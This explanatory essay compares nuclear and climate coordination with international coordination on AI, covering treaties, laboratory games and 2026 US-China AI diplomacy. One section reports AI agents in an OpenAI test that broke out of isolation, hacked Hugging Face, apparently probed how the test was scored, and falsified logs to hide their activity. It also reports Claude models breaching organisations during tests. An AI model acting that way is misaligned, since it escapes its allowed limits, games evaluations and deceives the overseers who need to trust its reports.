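Kennedy was warning of what might happen if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed, so his numbers are a rough guide to what would have happened without a treaty. A state may also join because it has no interest in the bomb, which would make the treaty look more effective than it is. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. American power also helped the treaty. In the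 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to stop work that could have led to a bomb.

Members review the treaty about every five years, and any final document needs unanimous approval. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one, the third failure in a row. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Negotiators had already weakened the 2026 draft considerably by removing expressions of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

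Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran for the conference's failure to agree on a final document, and argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports that members also remained divided six months later over disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear technology, the three parts of the treaty's original bargain. The treaty stays in force without a final document, so the failure weakens its authority more than its rules.

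### Use in war and accidents

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Governments may have held back because they feared retaliation. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues that a growing moral revulsion against the weapons also restrained American leaders, even when they faced opponents who could not retaliate in kind. Neither explanation relies much on treaties, although a few modest agreements, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, aimed directly at preventing nuclear war.

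Luck probably played a part too. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a simulated attack into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the plane from which the president was to command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. On this occasion, officers had time to check the warning satellites and radars directly, and within minutes they had done so and found no missiles.

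The record on accidents is similar, with no accidental nuclear explosion but some narrow escapes. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and that bomb went through most of the steps that arm it. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He also thought that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have closed the switch.

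The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Two of them scattered plutonium, one over Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and the other near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. After Thule, the Air Force stopped routinely keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, without waiting for an agreement with the Soviet Union. Some of the danger remains. Kristensen and Korda estimate that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, ready for launch at short notice.

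### Locks on the weapons

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the view that technical safety need not wait for coordination. By 1960 the United States had stationed many of them with its allies in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year were alarmed to find that in some places only one American guard stood between an allied pilot and a usable bomb. Engineers developed a lock called a permissive action link, which keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit these locks to American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The American stockpile was still growing at the time and peaked in 1967.

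A safety lock only works if its owners use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that they would not slow down a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the Air Force gave up the protection of the codes to avoid a delay of a few seconds.

American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear of them.

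Sharing more than the basic idea is harder. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares cases in which the United States helped other nuclear states, or declined to. He argues that the outcome depends largely on how complex the technology is. Engineers can learn enough from a speech to build a simple lock. Advanced locks sit deep inside the weapon, so engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time, which may reveal how their weapons work. American and Russian laboratories cooperated this way in the 1990s, while American help to China and Pakistan was much more limited.

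Sharing locks has other risks. A government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep them at higher readiness, which would cancel some of the benefit. The recipient may also distrust the locks, as Pakistan did when it feared that American ones might contain a hidden switch that could disable its weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for helping a rival with AI safety, but warns that technical help could improve China's AI capabilities. It suggests that talks about managing risks and reporting incidents may be safer.

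### Satellites and the first limits

Satellites made an agreement possible, whereas locks had made weapons safer without one. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. The same obstacle had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), describe it as a general problem, since inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an enemy attack.

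In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, and the Soviet Union soon had satellites of its own. Each could count the other's missile silos and watch its submarine yards without sending in an inspector. In SALT I, the two sides agreed to verify compliance with "national technical means", which mainly meant satellites, and not to interfere with each other's.

Both sides had built the satellites for espionage rather than arms control, much as early solar cells were built for spacecraft. Satellites were also not enough by themselves to bring about an agreement, since SALT I came twelve years after the first satellite film. For much of that time the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage.

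SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, partly because a satellite can see a silo but cannot count the warheads inside the missile. Later treaties closed that gap with inspectors on the ground, which became possible more because Gorbachev's government agreed to let them in than because of any new invention. Engineers also contributed to verification. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites American and Soviet work on nuclear verification as an early case of rivals cooperating on a dangerous technology. In 1988, for example, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare methods of checking a limit on tests.

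### Was the standard too low?

People hopeful about treaties often cite the NPT as a success. Critics answer that it succeeded only by a standard that would be useless for AI. Five states kept the bomb, several others built it later, and the arms race went on. The world survived this because a state can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them. If anyone who built superintelligence without solving alignment would lose control of it, one builder could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

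Defenders of the treaty reply that it was meant mainly to stop more states from getting the bomb, not to disarm the first five quickly. They argue that if no state had had the bomb in 1968, the same promises and inspections would have been meant to keep it that way. This is a fair defence of the treaty, but it doesn't show that the promises and inspections would have worked. India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa all built their first weapons after 1968, most of them because they feared a neighbour or a superpower.

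A calculation with invented figures shows how much the standard matters. If twenty states wanted a dangerous technology and a treaty had a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, two would acquire it on average. That would look like a success compared with Kennedy's forecast, but the chance that none would acquire it is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). To have a 90% chance of stopping all twenty, the treaty would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each one. In practice the cases are not independent, since India's bomb gave Pakistan a reason to build one.

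So the critics are right that the NPT's record would not be good enough if a single failure were fatal. Whether one would be fatal with AI depends partly on technical work. If safe methods were so cheap that nearly every developer used them, or if a careful developer could protect the world from a reckless one, an AI agreement could be violated occasionally without disaster.

The comparison may also be unfair to coordination, because governments wanted the bomb for the safety it seemed to give them. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. If they had found that it would, no government that believed them could have gained anything by setting one off, and the choice between racing and restraint would have looked more like Carlsmith's stag hunt. States have never had to coordinate on a weapon of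 that kind, so the nuclear record provides little evidence of how well they would do it.

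## Do these records predict how coordination on AI will go?

People who agree on the facts of nuclear history still draw opposite lessons from it. In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described an argument he often had with other people who work on existential risk. One camp, which he leaned towards, sees a total mess of near misses and reckless decisions. The other camp points out that since 1945 nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war or set one off by accident. They see this as the best possible outcome and think that perhaps humanity handles dangerous technology well. Shlegeris reported that people in the first camp tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40–80%, and people in the second at 1–10%.

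Much of the dialogue is about which predictions should count. The optimist asks what the two of them would have bet in 1945 on the number of nuclear weapons used in war over the next fifty years. Shlegeris admits that he would have lost that bet, but says he would have won many others, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine. The Soviet Union came close with "Dead Hand", a system meant to launch its missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders. He might have given a 30% chance to nobody using the bomb, which would not have been a bad forecast. He suspects the optimist would have given a 5% chance to several reckless acts that he himself would have put at 30%.

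Suppose the optimist gave a 90% chance to nobody using the bomb and a 5% chance to each reckless act, while the pessimist gave 30% to each of these outcomes. Nobody used the bomb, but suppose two of the reckless acts took place. If we treat the events as independent, the pessimist gave the actual history a probability of 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), twelve times the optimist's roughly 0.2% (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05).

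David Manheim objected in a later comment that Shlegeris had left out the bets he would have lost. States agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the SALT agreements, set up inspections, and persuaded South Africa, Libya and several former Soviet republics to give up their weapons or programmes. Manheim wrote that someone who bet every year against any new step of this kind would have won in many years, but not all. If the list of bets also includes two treaties to which the pessimist gave 5% and the optimist 30%, the optimist scores three times better. So the score depends on who chooses the bets, and both men chose theirs knowing what had happened.

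Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, mostly agreed with the optimist. He argued that if really bad failures have been absent for so long, something probably makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. He applied this mainly to accidents, which almost everyone wants to prevent, and less to wars such as the Second World War, which killed about 2% of humanity, because some people want to fight them. Shah also said he was hardly complacent. As an illustration, he started with a 0.1% chance that a given powerful technology would cause human extinction by accident and raised it to about 10% for AI, which multiplies the odds by about a hundred. To reach 50%, the evidence would have to multiply those starting odds by about a thousand.

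Nobody can check whether an unknown filter would work on AI. Parts of the nuclear filter are known, such as the extra sensors that exposed the false alarm of 1979 and the arming steps of the Goldsboro bomb. Those safeguards are specific to warning systems and bombs, so AI developers would have to build their own. A general filter, such as people taking more care when more is at stake, would carry over better. Shlegeris saw no sign of one, because states did not seem to have done noticeably better on nuclear weapons than on smaller problems. Their best performance so far was on ozone depletion, which was probably less dangerous than nuclear war.

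### Survivor bias

The clean nuclear record may also reflect survivorship bias. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to draw lessons from it, so the past may look safer to survivors than the future they should expect. Lukas Finnveden worked through an example in the comments on Shlegeris's post to see how much this matters.

He starts from even odds that humans are competent at handling dangerous technology. If they are, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, a 20% chance that only 5% of people survive, and a 70% chance that everyone survives. If they are not, there is a 70% chance that everyone dies, a 20% chance that only 5% survive, and a 10% chance that everyone survives. We then observe that everyone has survived. By ordinary reasoning, the odds of competence are now 70 to 10, or 7 to 1, which is a probability of 87.5%.

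Survivor bias becomes a concern if many worlds exist and their histories turn out in these proportions. (Finnveden assumes a finite version of this for the example, though he thinks that version is probably false.) The answer then depends on which rule for reasoning about one's own existence is right, and philosophers disagree about this.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Here the class is everyone alive this year. Out of a hundred worlds of competent humans, 70 keep their whole population and 20 keep a twentieth each, which adds up to one more full population. So 70 out of every 71 living people are in an undamaged world. In worlds of incompetent humans, the figure is 10 out of 11. Most survivors see an undamaged world either way, so seeing one raises the probability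 of competence only from 50% to about 52%.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist, in proportion to their number. Competence leaves 71 full populations alive and incompetence leaves 11, so being alive favours competence by 71 to 11. Combining this with the evidence from the undamaged world gives odds of 70 to 10, or 87.5% again, because the adjustment for existing exactly cancels the correction for survivor bias.

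Even if self-sampling is the right rule, the 52% figure depends heavily on who is in the reference class and how deadly the disasters are. Finnveden notes that the reference class need not be limited to people alive this year. If it also includes past generations, ten times as numerous as the present one, self-sampling gives about 87%. It would also give about 87% if every disaster in Finnveden's example killed a tenth of the population instead of all or nearly all of it. Shah observed that no man-made disaster has killed even 10% of humanity, and that survivor bias can explain little of this, since nine tenths of people would have survived such a disaster.

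Shlegeris accepted much of this, because he thought a nuclear war could easily have left survivors. Survivor bias is therefore a weak reason for pessimists to discount the nuclear record. It would matter more for a technology that either kills everyone or does no harm, since a clean record would then offer little reassurance.

### Games about shared thresholds

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether people cooperate better when more is at stake. Students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

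If every player pays a fair share of €20, everyone keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at a 50% risk and €36 at a 10% risk. So at 10%, players concerned only with money had good reason to let the fund fail, and all ten groups did. At 50%, one group in ten reached the target. At 90%, about half of the groups still failed, although success was worth five times as much as doing nothing. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which reused the game, also reports this failure rate. Higher stakes do improve cooperation, as the optimist in the dialogue claims, but in this game they left a large chance of disaster.

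Those players knew how much they had to raise. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when nobody knows the threshold, the level of a shared activity at which a catastrophe begins. In an experiment published in 2012, they found that groups coped well with uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to cause that collapse.

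The experiment put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others a computer drew it at random from a range around 150, after everyone had paid. Before paying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

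Theory predicts that cooperation will break down sharply once the range of possible thresholds is wide enough. Suppose the others have done their share and you could buy one last expensive chip, at a net cost of €0.95 after the €0.05 you get back. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, that chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so it is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, and you are better off keeping your money. The break comes at a range of about 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of a chip.

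| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed roughly where the theory predicted. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that didn't contribute enough to be certain of escaping still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. Once the range was 20 chips wide, no group escaped. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that when the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A wide range removes that enforcement because each player can hope that withholding a chip will make no difference.

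In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether groups do better when they learn more about the threshold partway through. They had 240 people play a ten-round game much like Milinski's. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% raised enough. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% raised $120, the average value. Other groups started with that same range but learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and 40% of them raised $120. Among groups who learned that it lay between $108 and $132, 70% raised $120. With only ten groups per version, the improvement from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant. Even with the narrowest range, only 20% of groups raised the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, though that was just $22 per player.

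If these results carry over to AI, they seem discouraging at first. Nobody knows what level of capability would lead to a loss of control, or whether that level would be the same for every design. Two developers could both fear a catastrophe and still build more capable systems, each thinking that the next one probably won't cause it. Research that narrowed the range of levels at which control might be lost could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than another declaration that the danger exists.

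But in Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the dividing line moves outwards as the loss from catastrophe grows, which is a reason for hope that their experiment didn't test. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would be at about 158 chips, and even the 100–200 range would be narrow enough for cooperation to hold. A developer who expects to die in the catastrophe has far more to lose than €15. However, the line moves inwards if players lose a lot by holding back, and developers could lose a great deal by giving up a lead in AI. Cooperation would then depend on how they weigh that loss against the loss from catastrophe.

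### From students to states

Emilie Hafner-Burton, in *Elite Decision-Making and International Law*, warns against applying findings from students and the general public to the small groups who make most decisions about law and governance. Members of these groups rarely agree to take part in experiments, and when they do, they can answer differently from the public. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (2025) put the same questions to ordinary Americans and US State Department employees, and found the employees more opposed to military action against other democracies.

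Governments differ from student players in more than experience. A student decides alone, within an hour or so, and doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone. A government contains ministries that disagree, faces voters or rivals at home, and may lose office before the consequences arrive. States can also do things that the rules of these games forbid, such as inspecting one another, imposing sanctions or paying a reluctant country to join. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that an uncertain threshold calls for enforcement like the Montreal Protocol's. Players in the laboratory also all believe that the threshold exists, because the experimenter has told them it does.

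The success rates therefore don't predict how a treaty would fare. The differences between versions of a game are more informative, because similar people played under rules that differed in one respect. A change that affected the students' behaviour so much would probably affect governments too, especially since it worked through self-interest.

### How AI differs from the two cases

Both the dialogue and the experiments suggest looking more at the particular problem than at humanity's general ability to coordinate. AI resembles climate change in some respects and nuclear weapons in others.

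| | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a lone defector gets | Savings, and slightly more warming | A military advantage until rivals catch up | Possibly lasting dominance, possibly a catastrophe that includes the defector |
| Who has to cooperate | Most large economies | Nine armed states, and others that could build the bomb | At first a few companies and the governments over them |
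| What outsiders can see | Fuel use and, roughly, emissions | Tests, silos, large plants | Large data centres, but not easily what runs in them |
| Time to negotiate | Decades | Decades | Unknown, perhaps a few years |
| Agreement about the danger | Wide among scientists | Nearly complete about what a bomb does | Deeply divided |

The most important difference may be what one party gains by defecting alone. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) compares the two problems as games. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) According to the essay, problems such as overfishing begin as prisoner's dilemmas, but the gain from cheating shrinks as the fish disappear, until cooperation is plainly better for everyone. With AI the gain does not shrink. A lead may grow with use, the race may have only one decisive round, and a rival's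 progress is hard to see. Each side would therefore do best by racing, whether or not the other holds back.

The essay is too optimistic about climate change. More damage does not by itself stop free-riding, and cheap solar power changed the incentives more than visible damage did. The essay may be too pessimistic about AI because, as it notes, a racer benefits from winning only if it can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. If the racer would probably lose along with everyone else, the game is closer to the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes.

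The more a country values winning, the more risk of catastrophe it should accept before it stops racing. Suppose restraint is safe, and the country values shared restraint at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and winning alone at *w*. If its rival holds back, racing is better than restraint only when (1 − *p*)*w* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. A country that thinks winning is 10% better than restraint should stop racing once *p* exceeds about 9%. A country that thinks winning is twice as good should race until *p* reaches 50%. The optimists in Shlegeris's dialogue, who put the risk at 1–10%, could find racing worthwhile on either valuation, while someone who puts it at 80% would find it foolish on both. Two governments facing the same technology could therefore be playing different games because their beliefs about it differ.

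The nuclear record is less reassuring about AI than it seems. A state that fell behind in the nuclear race could still catch up and threaten to retaliate, which gave the leader a reason to be careful. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that a country beaten to superintelligence could make no similar threat. Its nuclear weapons would still have some deterrent value unless the winner could disable them, but nobody can guarantee that the winner couldn't. SALT I also came twelve years after the first film from a spy satellite, and a similar delay could outlast the period in which limits on AI would be useful.

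A first agreement on AI would need only a few companies and governments, because training the most capable systems takes huge quantities of specialised chips. That number is closer to the couple of dozen firms that made CFCs than to the billions of people who burn fossil fuels. Having so few parties is an advantage, but it may not last. If chips keep improving and methods keep spreading while the leading companies hold back from training more capable systems, more groups will later be able to train such systems themselves.

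People disagree much more about the danger of AI than about what a hydrogen bomb does to a city, though disagreement within the industry has narrowed. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). People can sign such a statement without agreeing on where the threshold lies, and the laboratory games suggest that agreeing on the threshold is harder and more important.

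*Is AI safety the new climate change?* suggests that AI safety, like climate change, is mainly a political problem, with fixes available but too little will to apply them. It quotes Shlegeris, who used to think that solving misalignment would take a brilliant insight and now believes that some 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem. If he is right, restraint requires less sacrifice than it seemed to in 2020. But nobody can yet check whether those measures would work on a superintelligence, whereas an engineer can measure a solar panel's output the day it is installed.

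### Could a few people stop the race?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, emphasizes how few actors there are. She asks what would stop Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei from arranging a pause if all four wanted one. They are rich, clever and well connected, and one of them was a team world champion at the board game Diplomacy. They could hire people to work out how to verify a pause. China's leader would have to agree too, but Grace doubts that he would be unmoved by reason or incentives, or that he would build AI no matter how dangerous it was to his own country.

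One reply is that no company can stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that none can risk slowing down first. That explains why no company has stopped unilaterally, but Grace is asking about a joint pause, which would remove this difficulty.

A better objection is that these men have less power than they appear to. Much of it depends on investors, directors and staff who back them because they expect progress. The board might replace a chief executive who agreed to halt, and money and researchers might move to a firm outside the agreement. OpenAI's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023 partly supports this objection, because formal authority alone did not decide who ran the company. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but nearly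 all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week.

The objection weakens if the people a leader's power depends on also want a pause. More than 1,200 employees have now asked for the means to slow down, so some staff might follow a leader who used them. Investors are a harder case, since a long halt could destroy much of what they paid for. This is a reason to involve governments, because under a law that binds every company, no chief executive would have to defend the decision to shareholders. Grace's question still matters, because "arms race" is not an explanation until someone says who would refuse to pause and what it would take to change that person's mind.

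### Ceiling, budget or skill?

Any limit on humanity's capacity to coordinate depends on the problem and its incentives. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, success among similar groups fell from eight in ten to none when the threshold changed from an exact number to a range of 20 chips. States also did far better under the Montreal Protocol than under Kyoto, although the two treaties were adopted within ten years of each other and involved many of the same governments. The record on climate change therefore cannot show how well states can coordinate on AI. They could still fall short, particularly if the leading governments go on believing that they can race and win.

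The laboratory games don't test whether coordinating on one problem leaves less capacity for others, because each group had only one problem to solve. History gives some evidence that states can coordinate on several at once. They agreed on both the Montreal Protocol and the INF treaty in 1987, and between 1990 and 1992 they strengthened the Montreal Protocol, signed START I and adopted the climate convention. Different ministries and experts handled most of this work, which may be why one negotiation did not crowd out the others. The end of the Cold War also made many agreements easier at once, so those years may show what diplomats can do in unusually good conditions. Presidents' attention could still be in short supply, and an AI treaty might need more of their personal involvement than an ozone treaty did.

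Some evidence supports treating coordination as a skill, but it is mixed. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures, but determined free riders ignored these messages. Barrett and Dannenberg later ran a game in which players reviewed one another's pledges and contributions, much as countries do under the Paris Agreement. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the reviews led players to promise more but contribute barely more.

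Experience from one treaty doesn't reliably carry over to the next. Climate negotiators followed the ozone negotiators' pattern of a general convention first and a protocol with binding limits later, but the Kyoto Protocol achieved much less than the Montreal Protocol. Skills can also fade. One commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested that groups form easily but coordinate less well as they age, and cited cheating scandals in the American nuclear force as evidence. New START's inspectors have not visited a base since 2020, and the people with that experience are getting older.

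## How much international coordination on AI exists so far?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Twenty other countries had called for much more, and the leading American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord. No international agreement limits the capabilities of the AI systems people may build.

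A scale with five steps helps to compare these agreements with one another and with older ones:

- Talk: the parties exchange views and may declare shared aims.
- Notification: they tell one another about certain events, such as accidents.
- Shared standards: they accept the same rules for testing or handling AI, whether or not anyone checks.
- Verified limits: they cap what each may build or use, and can check that the others comply.
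- Enforced halt: they stop, and anyone who carries on faces a penalty large enough to make it a bad bargain.

The scale measures how much an agreement demands, not how much good it does. For example, a hotline could prevent a war, while a cap would change nothing if it were set too high.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Much of the diplomacy since the summer refers to a July incident in which AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI. The company was testing the hacking skills of the agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages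 and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to work out how the test was scored. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Later, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). None of these was a full loss of control, because the companies could apparently still stop the agents once they noticed.

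### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, according to China Daily. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and then held no direct talks on AI safety for two years, although Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chinese and Western experts kept meeting unofficially, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* counts 12 separate series of these talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open an official dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

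The dialogue became more concrete when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not confined to systems more capable than the best humans. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Both governments confirmed that they would also set up a channel for communicating about incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

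The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might well not meet Chan's.

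They would also have to decide whether the channel covers deliberate attacks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends leaving clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms. It would also put civilian agencies in charge, because political shocks are more likely to disrupt military contacts. But during an attack, nobody may know for days whether a state is behind it. A rule that excludes hostile acts could then keep both governments from using the channel when they most need it, unless they agree to use it while the cause is still uncertain.

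Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The July breach shows why. OpenAI did not know who was responsible until a week after the attack ended, so even a perfect line between the two capitals could not have told Beijing sooner. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns more broadly that without agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

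MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend limiting the US-China dialogue to an exchange of technical practices, without negotiation or discussion of export controls. They want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, and cite the stalled Geneva meeting of 2024 as a reason. This would put the dialogue at the first step of the scale, but it could reach shared standards if engineers on both sides adopted the same practices.

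### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and said they were establishing the incident channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

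Trump and Xi then discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published a joint text on AI, so the promised exchange took place only if the leaders' conversation counts.

Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement on American television the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described it in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own targets during an operation approved by a general would break the first rule but satisfy the second. Xi spoke more generally, calling for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under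 human control, according to a Xinhua report relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

If both governments wrote down one version, they would have a shared standard that extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or spent two seconds approving the machine's.

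Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, without saying what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). This was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. But at the Shenzhen summit he had also said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead. The two leaders are due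 to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far the dialogue amounts to talk, plus a promise of notification.

### The call from twenty countries

A few days before Xi's visit to Washington, 22 political leaders launched a declaration called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. They represented the European Union and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, the leaders want companies to publish their safety procedures and submit to compulsory tests and independent review. They also want governments to agree on shared rules and alert each other to serious incidents. They call on the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and bring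 states together when AI crosses certain levels of capability. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

The declaration proposes measures ranging from notification to something close to verified limits, but it is only a statement. The United States, China, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign it, so the signatories want rules for AI systems that mostly come from countries outside the group.

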